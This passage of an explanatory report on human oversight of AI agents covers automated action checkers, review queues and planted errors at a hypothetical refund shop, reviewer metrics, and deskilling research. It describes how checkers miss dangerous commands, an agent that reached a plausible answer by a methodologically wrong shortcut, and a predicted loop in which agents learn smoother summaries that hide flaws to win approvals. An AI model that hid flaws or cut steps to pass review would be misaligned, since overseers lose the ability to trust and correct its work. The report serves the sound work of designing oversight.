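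However, AI reviewers are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well they find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. In the eighteen months to February 2026, the share of errors found by the best models rose from about 30% to about 83%. In July, one model found 99% in the part of the test where each paper had a single error.

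An AI reviewer therefore won't necessarily miss most of an AI author's errors. But the 99% catch rate doesn't account for false alarms. The test also uses a fixed list of error types, so it doesn't measure how well a reviewer would notice that the author had answered the wrong question.

### What people still have to do

Each of these checks compares an agent's work with something a person chose or wrote, such as a limit, a test or a request. People therefore still have to decide what the agent is for, and revise that decision when circumstances change. In auto mode, they also decide which systems count as trusted. By default, Anthropic's checker treats only the user's current project as trusted, but the user can add the company's other systems. If the added systems include a storage service that outside contractors can read, the checker may treat a confidential upload to it as internal.

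People also have to handle exceptions, and it should be clear who made them. To carry out an action that auto mode never approves, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Similarly, a shop manager could issue the £120 refund from their own account, without raising the agent's limit.

High-stakes changes need human review even with a good checker. In the earlier example of a database deletion, the expected loss was $500 per action. A checker that misses 17% of mistakes would reduce that to $85. Paid testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the checker had missed, but preventing 5% of an $85 loss would save about $4, which is more than the $1.50 cost of a review. These rates come from different experiments, so the estimate is rough. A reviewer who reads the change carefully should do better than the testers did.

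Finally, somebody has to audit the checker. The audit should include a sample of the actions the checker allowed, since any it should have stopped will be among them. The auditor shouldn't be a copy of the checker's model. The operator needs to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the checker, which can happen often. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its checker.

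## How can an organisation run and measure validation work?

Suppose the online shop receives 400 refund requests a day, and its software lets the agent pay most of them without asking anyone. The shop still has to decide which requests a person sees, how many one person can review, and what happens when there are too many. It also needs to know how many mistakes get through, which it can't learn by counting the ones it finds.

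### Sorting the refund agent's actions

The shop can sort the agent's actions by how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action | If it goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or the policy | Little harm until the agent acts on it | None, but the software logs it |
| Pay a first refund of up to £100 that passes every fixed rule | Small loss, hard to recover after payment | Automated checks, a one-day delay and a random sample |
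| Pay more than £100, a second claim on an order, or an exception to the policy | Larger loss, possible fraud | Full review before payment |
| Refund many orders at once | Very large loss from one misunderstanding | Two people review the plan and the first ten refunds |
| Change the refund limits or the agent's own access | Later checks may stop working | The agent can't do this; a manager does |

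The one-day delay makes ordinary refunds easier to undo. A reviewer who finds a wrong refund in the sample can stop it and look for others like it before the money goes out. However, every customer waits a day longer for a refund.

The shop should set the £100 line using the cost rule and its own error rates, so a cautious shop would start lower and raise the line as results come in. Fraudsters who discover the line will claim £95, which is a reason to add each customer's claims together. The software, rather than the agent, should sort cases using the order and payment records, because an agent that misunderstood a case could also fail to send it for review.

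### A limit for each reviewer

Suppose the sorting leaves 30 refunds a day for full review. Reviewers also check 10 ordinary refunds chosen at random and one planted error, a known mistake that the shop puts in the queue to test them. That makes 41 cases a day.

To set a limit, the shop needs to know how long a proper review takes. It can time a few reviews in which the worker opens the order, the photograph and the policy. The average from past logs would be too low if it included two-second approvals. Suppose the answer is five minutes, or 12 cases an hour, and each reviewer spends two and a half hours a day on reviews. Delays grow steeply as a reviewer nears full capacity, so the shop plans to use only 80% of that time:

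2.5 × 12 × 0.8 = 24 cases a day

Two reviewers can then handle 48 cases, which covers the usual 41. The shop trains four people, so that two review each day and the others can step in.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of the work involved in overseeing agents in practice, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that organisations should give this work dedicated time, training and staff instead of adding it informally to a full workload. For the shop, this means relieving each reviewer on duty of two and a half hours of other work.

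### When the queue exceeds the limit

A kettle recall doubles the full reviews from 30 to 60 a day. The total rises to 71 cases, 23 more than two reviewers can handle. The shop should have written down beforehand what happens next:

1. A third trained worker joins, which raises the capacity to 72.
2. If nobody is free, the agent pauses work that can wait, such as goodwill vouchers that also need approval.
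3. If 24 cases are still waiting, the software stops the agent from opening new requests of the kinds that need review. Ordinary refunds continue.

When the queue is long, held refunds still wait for review and reviewers still get the same time for each case, so some customers will wait longer. A manager under pressure may want to raise the £100 threshold, which can be sensible provided the manager records the decision and increases the random sample for a while.

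*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for managing groups of interacting agents from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. One of the failures it examines is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". A cap on the number of cases awaiting a decision addresses this by making the agent wait for people once the cap is reached.

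### Who may stop the agent

According to Passi and Singh, an organisation should name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order it to redo work, inspect its trace or contest a result before anyone relies on it. At the shop, any reviewer could pause payments without asking permission. Only the support manager could restart them, after finding the cause, and an engineer on duty could cut the agent's access to the payment system if the pause failed. The shop deliberately made it easier to stop the agent than to restart it, because a needless pause would delay some refunds by an hour or two, while a late one could lead to hundreds of wrong payments.

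The shop can list some triggers so that people know when to press the pause button. Examples are two wrong refunds with the same cause in one day, hourly payments at twice their usual level, or a mismatch between the agent's report and the payment record.

The shop can stop only its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. If customers begin to send their own agents to claim refunds, the shop can halt its agent and refuse messages from the customers' agents, but it can't switch those agents off.

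### Deciding what counts as a mistake

An organisation has to define what counts as a mistake before it can measure its reviewers, and this can be difficult. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. The scientists run the agents on repeatable tasks and then examine the outputs, traces and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously.

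One task used videos of fruit flies near a light that switched on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

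A refund agent could similarly pay £60 for a broken kettle without opening the photograph. The amount is right this time, but a customer with an undamaged kettle would get £60 too. The shop should therefore count a skipped step as a mistake, and reviewers should check the agent's steps even in some cases where the amount is correct.

Reviewers can't read everything, though. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that log at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes, nearly six times as long as the shop allows for a refund.

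Ryo had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as standing or swinging. The check relied on knowing that a fly's left and right front legs should alternate when it walks. Ryo plotted the positions of both legs, and if they didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A shop could similarly plot refunds for returned goods against parcels arriving at the warehouse.

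Such a plot can look fine when the result is wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the plot, so somebody would have to compare a few labels with the video to notice the shift.

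The scientists also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions might give the agent the solution, so its success would be weak evidence of how well it would do for other scientists. With sparse instructions, the agent had to guess the rest. The shop's choice is simpler because it can test the agent with the instructions it will actually use.

This fieldwork shows how mistakes can go unnoticed and what it takes to find them, but not how often they occur. It also isn't independent of two other sources on this subject, since Passi co-wrote both the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the interview study of developers who oversee coding agents.

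### Estimating missed mistakes with planted errors

To plant an error, the shop adds a refund request with a known mistake to the queue and blocks the payment whatever the reviewer decides. Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%, and find 14 real errors over the same period. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 14 are 70% of the total:

14 / 0.7 = 20

About 20 real errors therefore reached the reviewers, who missed about six.

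With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. That puts the total number of real errors between about 17 and 25, and the number missed between about 3 and 11. The actual ranges are wider, because luck also affects how many real errors the reviewers found.

The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones and that reviewers can't tell which errors are planted. If reviewers catch only half of the real errors, they found 14 and missed another 14. Old mistakes with new names and amounts make realistic planted errors, but they tend to be too easy to catch, since somebody caught them the first time. The shop can add harder ones, such as a correct amount that the agent reached by skipping a step.

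The estimate covers only the cases that reviewers see, not the 370 ordinary refunds that go out each day without full review.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Many airports plant fake threats in the X-ray images that security screeners inspect. A system inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of real passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without the added picture, and if not, staff examine the bag itself.

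According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), threat image projection is used to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measure their performance.

The best evidence on measuring screeners with planted threats comes from a European airport that showed 728 screeners about 1.2 million of them over four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues asked how many planted threats a screener must see before their score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. The usual minimum is 0.7 for a first impression and 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person.

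In the first half-year, 93 planted threats per screener were enough for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7. In the last half-year, it took 189, because nearly all the screeners scored highly and their scores differed little. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

Reliability rose with the number of planted threats as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

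k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a k of about 3.9, which means about 360 planted threats instead of 93. The refund shop plants one error a day, so it will have 50 results for the team after ten weeks. With four reviewers, it would need 400 working days to collect 100 results for each person. A shop of this size can use planted errors to measure its team, but not to rank individuals fairly.

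Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-threat score went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted threats, so the shop's 70% is probably somewhat higher than its detection rate for real problems.

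Unrealistic pictures are one possible reason for the difference. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 other screeners caught threats more easily when the threats lined up badly with the rest of the bag. The effect was small. Without such images, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

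It is less clear whether planted threats make people better at the job. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 71 professional screeners caught more threats when half of the bags contained one than when one in eight did. They also rejected more harmless bags, in line with the low-prevalence effect. Planting more errors would therefore probably raise both the refund team's catch rate and its false alarms. One planted error in 41 cases may be too few to have much effect.

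Feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe after learning that it contains no planted threat. Similarly, a refund reviewer who learns that a suspicious case wasn't a test could assume that the claim is legitimate.

### Counting false alarms as well

To measure false alarms, the shop also needs cases that it knows are fine. Suppose Ana catches 70% of planted errors and rejects 5% of good refunds, while Ben catches 84% and rejects 16%. Ben may simply be quicker to reject. A standard measure of the ability to tell good from bad, whatever the person's readiness to reject, is

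d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Ana scores 2.17 and Ben 1.99, so on this measure Ana is slightly better at the task.

Buser argues that d′ is the wrong measure for baggage screening because it made screeners look more able when threats became rarer. Her preferred version allows screeners' impressions of dangerous bags to vary more than their impressions of safe ones. With her estimate of the ratio between the two spreads, Ana scores 1.89 and Ben 1.95, so the ranking depends on an assumption that a shop can't easily test. It's simpler for the manager to look at both rates and use the cost rule to choose the combination that suits the shop.

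### Estimating the total from two reviewers

The shop can also estimate missed errors without planting any. Two people review the same batch of refunds separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is

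12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so they probably missed one. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, agree on what an error is, and find every error equally easy to catch. The last assumption is rarely true. If the batch also contained ten forged photographs that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total would be 25, but the estimate would still be 15. Obvious errors appear on both lists and make the reviewers look more thorough than they are, so the estimate is usually too low. It can be too high if the reviewers look for different things, such as amounts and photographs, because their lists then overlap less.

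Small counts also make the estimate unstable. If seven errors had been on both lists instead of eight, it would have been about 17.

### What a clean sample proves

The shop relies on its random sample for the ordinary refunds. Suppose it samples ten a day and reviewers find no errors in the 300 refunds collected after six weeks. If a share p of all ordinary refunds were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

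This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d, the chance of a clean result is (1 − d × p)³⁰⁰, and the limit becomes 1% divided by d. The error rate could then be as high as 2% at a catch rate of 50%, or 1.4% at the 70% measured with the planted errors.

The shop pays about 11,100 ordinary refunds in those six weeks, so even the 1% limit allows for about 111 wrong ones.

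The sample must be random and drawn from all the ordinary refunds. If reviewers choose cases that look interesting, or skip those with long messages, the calculation is no longer valid. The agent must also stay the same throughout. If the supplier replaces the language model in week four, the samples from the first three weeks come from a different agent. A random sample also contains few cases of any rare kind. If 2% of orders involve a voucher, only about six of the 300 sampled will, so a shop that worries about vouchers should sample those orders separately.

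### Breaks, rotation and second reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list staffing measures that might keep reviewers alert and honest. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and most of it comes from settings that don't involve work with agents.

| Measure | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Breaks | Tested on airport screeners: less distress, no change in detection |
| Fewer cases per hour | Field evidence from airport screeners |
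| Rotation between tasks | Common airport practice and older research on monitoring automation |
| A reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval | Proposal, argued from incentives |
| A second reviewer for important actions | Proposal |

European rules require airport screeners to take a ten-minute break or change tasks after 20 minutes of inspecting images. Buser tested this limit in a laboratory experiment with 71 screeners. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked for an hour without stopping. The groups detected threats equally well throughout, but the one without breaks reported more distress.

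In a four-month field study at an airport, Buser and colleagues let some screeners keep inspecting images for up to an hour. These screeners stopped after about 35 minutes on average. Their catch rate fell over a session only when they inspected many images per minute. They could stop when they felt tired, so the result doesn't show how people would perform if a manager made them continue.

For the shop, the number of cases per hour may therefore matter more than the exact timing of breaks. Sessions of 30 to 40 minutes are a reasonable starting point. But screeners are trained to look for threats and know that planted ones will appear. They also did much better late in a session than the testers who approved Claude Code's commands.

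Rotation can mean moving reviewers to other tasks or having them handle some refunds without the agent. The screeners in the laboratory kept up their performance for an hour, so the shop probably doesn't need to rotate people every 20 minutes to maintain its catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest dividing long or high-stakes work into shifts, which requires good notes so the next reviewer knows what is still in doubt.

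There is a good case for using reviewers who don't benefit from approval, even without a measured effect. A support worker who gets a bonus for closing cases has a reason to approve quickly. The shop can choose a reviewer without that bonus, or stop counting reviewed cases towards it. The second option is often better, because a reviewer from another department may know less about refunds.

Second reviews take a lot of time. In the example of the two lists, the second person doubled the reading time and found only two errors that the first had missed. For the shop's 30 full reviews a day, a second reviewer would need another two and a half hours. It makes more sense to reserve second reviews for bulk refunds, where one missed error can affect hundreds of payments. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

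### Surveillance and gaming

Organisations can also monitor reviewers without planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, and whether they disagree with the agent less as they tire. They also propose a new measure, which is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Airports already use test scores this way. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low on planted threats must have extra training, and some airports reward or penalise people according to their scores. With few planted errors, such penalties would often fall on reviewers who were just unlucky. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average would still score below 70% on a set of 20 about 9% of the time.

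Reviewers may also start trying to raise their scores instead of reviewing well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target. Reviewers judged on catching planted errors can learn to spot which errors are planted or warn colleagues about them, and those judged on review time can leave a case open while doing something else.

The shop can make reviewers' scores harder to game. It can report false alarms beside the catch rate, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting everything. It can also retire planted errors that nearly everyone catches, as Buser and colleagues advise airports to do when average scores approach 90%. For a covert test, a manager can pose as a customer with a false claim, which tests the agent, the rules and the reviewer together.

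The surveillance objection is harder to answer, because the shop can't measure its catch rate without recording what reviewers do. It can limit the harm by reporting results only for the team, deleting individual records after a few months and agreeing with staff beforehand what the data are for. The programme doesn't need to be secret. The airport screeners knew the system was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted how well they found real items.

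Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Managers should also consider whether they caused the problem. If the team's catch rate drops after the shop raises the limit from 24 cases a day to 40, the new limit is a more likely cause than four people becoming careless at once.

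## Does supervising AI wear down the skill to supervise it?

A team's catch rate can also fall slowly, because people who only check an agent's refunds get less practice at deciding refunds themselves. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants. More recent studies have measured how working with AI affects the skills of doctors and programmers, but none of them tested how well people supervise it.

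### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers who designed automated plants regarded human operators as unreliable, so they automated as many tasks as they could. This left operators with the tasks the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it failed.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that an operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace.

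An operator who has only been watching also knows less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, so those whose skills have declined face problems that require more skill than average.

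The same could happen at the online shop. A worker who handles every refund learns how customers usually describe a broken kettle, and so notices an odd claim. Once the agent handles the ordinary refunds, the worker loses that background.

But a worker who decides 15 difficult cases a day still gets plenty of practice. Bainbridge made the same point about plants with frequent alarms. Her argument is strongest for systems that almost never need human intervention, and she concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training.

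### How careless approvals could train worse agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent gathers the evidence, weighs the options and writes the explanation, its user has fewer occasions to do these things. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, because developers train AI models on people's reactions.

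Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 plans contain a flaw. A tired reviewer will still reject those 10 if the agent's summaries mention the flaws, but will approve all 100 if smoother summaries leave them out. A developer who treats approvals as a sign of success would then reward the smoother summaries, although the plans are identical. The next version of the agent would write more of them, and reviewers would find less to question. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever reviewers approve plans they haven't checked carefully.

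Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They support it with related findings, such as that people prefer models that agree with them, but don't cite a case in which tired reviewers made an agent harder to review. A developer can weaken the loop by checking a sample of approvals against their outcomes.

### Will people adapt, or stop being needed?

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out, that people already report trouble staying engaged, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

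The comparison with search engines shows that adapting to AI will be harder, but people may still manage it. Self-reports don't settle the question, because some describe gains in skill. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, who described learning new skills with AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but reduced connectivity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost an ability. The argument about the speed of change is more convincing, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again when the supplier replaces it.

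A second objection is that better explanations and logs will give reviewers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say an explanation helps only people with the knowledge and attention to question it. The Magentic-UI experiment supports them, because a clearer interface made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors. However, their argument applies mainly to tools that explain. A payment record showing an earlier refund can expose a mistake even to a reviewer with little skill.

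The third objection is that progress in alignment, or making AI systems do what people want, will remove the need for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight, and that users want conflicting things, so no agent can be perfect for everyone. The first answer is good enough for now. The second shows that companies must provide oversight, but doesn't show that the oversight works.

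They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which leaves people less room to correct them. But this also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because careless approvals do less damage if developers rarely train on them.

Automated checkers are a harder problem for their position than perfect alignment is. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker caught most of the dangerous commands, while people missed most of them. If software does most of the checking, a decline in reviewers' skill matters less. But people would still have to audit the checker and handle the exceptions, and Bainbridge argues that automation prepares them badly for such work.

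### What researchers have measured

The case for a decline in oversight combines several claims, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Experienced people do worse without AI after working with it | Measured in doctors, with conflicting results |
| People learn less when AI helps with an unfamiliar task | Measured in a randomised trial of programmers |
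| This loss of skill makes people miss more of an agent's mistakes | Predicted |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to review | Predicted |
| Fewer junior jobs will lead to a shortage of experienced reviewers | Predicted, partly from hiring figures |

### Doctors who worked with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They had almost 28 years' experience on average. Once the system was in place, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI help.

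The researchers compared only the examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra workload might explain the fall. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

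Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did 648 examinations without AI, about four fifths as many as before, and three months of slightly less practice is unlikely to undo skills built over decades. A change of habit seems more plausible. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI, and the Polish doctors may have kept a similar habit on days when they worked without it.

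*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform once they no longer have AI. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome measured was the number of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

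| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

However, the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp. AI also didn't improve their detection rate while they had it, so some may have paid little attention to it and had no chance to become dependent. The less experienced doctors were still learning their job during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

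Both studies measured how well doctors did the task themselves. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided would probably also notice fewer of those an AI system overlooks, but neither study tested this.

### Programmers who learned with AI

Reviewers may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

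The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why a program goes wrong) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, the result matters for human review, because people reviewing an agent's code need to recognise when it is wrong and why.

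How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Twelve participants mostly had it write or repair their code, and they fell into three groups with average scores from 24% to 39%. Another twelve asked it to explain the code or the concepts, and their three groups averaged from 65% to 86%. The second twelve averaged about 69% overall, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

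The quiz came right after the tasks, and the AI group might have caught up after a week of using the library. Participants also didn't have to review an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because users no longer have to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the result isn't limited to beginners. An experienced reviewer who lets an agent handle every new library may gradually lose the ability to check its work, even without forgetting anything.

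### Where will future reviewers come from?

Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. A similar concern now applies to junior jobs. Between early 2025 and 2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Wilmers and colleagues connect this with the spread of agents, and report that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

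These figures are shares, and Token Runner points out that the company tripled in size. If its technical teams also tripled, the number of juniors doubled, for example from 21 among 100 people to 42 among 300.

One company's hiring can't show whether there will be enough reviewers. Anthropic can recruit experienced people whom other employers trained, but employers as a whole can't do this for long. Anthropic is also unusual because it makes the agents it uses and has grown very fast. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report, and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing.

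Evidence from the wider labour market is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported on a Stanford study that found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the hiring report, saw no significant effect on the US labour market as a whole. Unemployment had risen no more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others. Both findings could be true, for example if young people who can't find a programming job take other work.

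A shortage of reviewers would also take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experienced reviewers, 40 of them retire each year, and juniors need five years to become experienced. If employers cut their intake of juniors from 40 a year to 13, the number of experienced reviewers stays the same for five years, because juniors already in training replace those who retire. It then falls by 27 a year, to 865 ten years after the cut. Whether this is a problem depends on how much human review employers still need by then.

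People who know the subject still get better results from agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and whether the session succeeded. Novices succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

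Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a future reviewer may need a working knowledge of the subject rather than decades of experience. The subject need not be programming. An accountant who tells the agent exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert at that task. If this is right, companies could recruit reviewers from many occupations, and a shortage of reviewers would be less severe.

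However, completing a task with an agent is different from catching its mistakes. The model's ratings of expertise also depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. Seven months of data also can't show whether expertise will matter as much with later agents.

### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. This may not be enough, because the doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on many days and their detection rate on those days still fell. But the study had no group that used AI all the time, so the unaided days may have prevented a larger fall.

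Each reviewer at the refund shop could spend two hours a week deciding ordinary refunds from scratch. At five minutes each, that is 24 refunds, and at $30 an hour it would cost $60 per reviewer. A colleague should check some of the decisions so that the reviewer gets feedback.

The shop would struggle to measure whether this works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%, it would need about 350 planted errors before the fall and 350 after. At one per working day, each set would take about 70 weeks to collect.

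Tests without AI can reveal differences that AI-assisted work hides. Yao (2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked their practice records to contests that prohibit AI. The results were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising. Once a year, the shop could likewise ask reviewers to decide a set of old refund cases without the agent's proposals.

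Juniors can learn by reviewing a case first and writing down their decision, then comparing it with a senior colleague's. But if Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn debugging by running into errors, juniors who only read an agent's finished work may not learn to work out what went wrong. So they should do some of the work themselves, including fixing their own errors. They may not have to avoid AI altogether. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, though they studied only six doctors.

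Training juniors takes up senior reviewers' time, which is already scarce. A trained junior may also move to a competitor, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others. Companies in the same field could reduce this problem by sharing the cost.

Past failures make useful training material, especially rare ones that reviewers might otherwise never see. The shop could give new reviewers the records of old cases, such as five refunds on one order, and ask them to find the mistake. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a system's failure rate makes operators distrust it, so these exercises should be separate from live work or identified as exercises afterwards.

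Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for new ones. A reviewer who has learned to spot duplicate refunds may still miss a mistake with a voucher. The training should therefore teach general methods, such as comparing the agent's account with the payment record and asking what the agent assumed. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to "provide intelligence" when the instructions don't cover the situation.

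## Should validating AI outputs be a profession?

A company hiring someone to review AI outputs has little evidence of which candidates are skilled. Accountants have qualifications that employers recognise, but the best-known certificates in AI governance rely on multiple-choice exams, which can't test whether the holder would spot a wrong refund. Several organisations, most of which would benefit, now want to build a recognised profession around checking AI.

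### Who is proposing it

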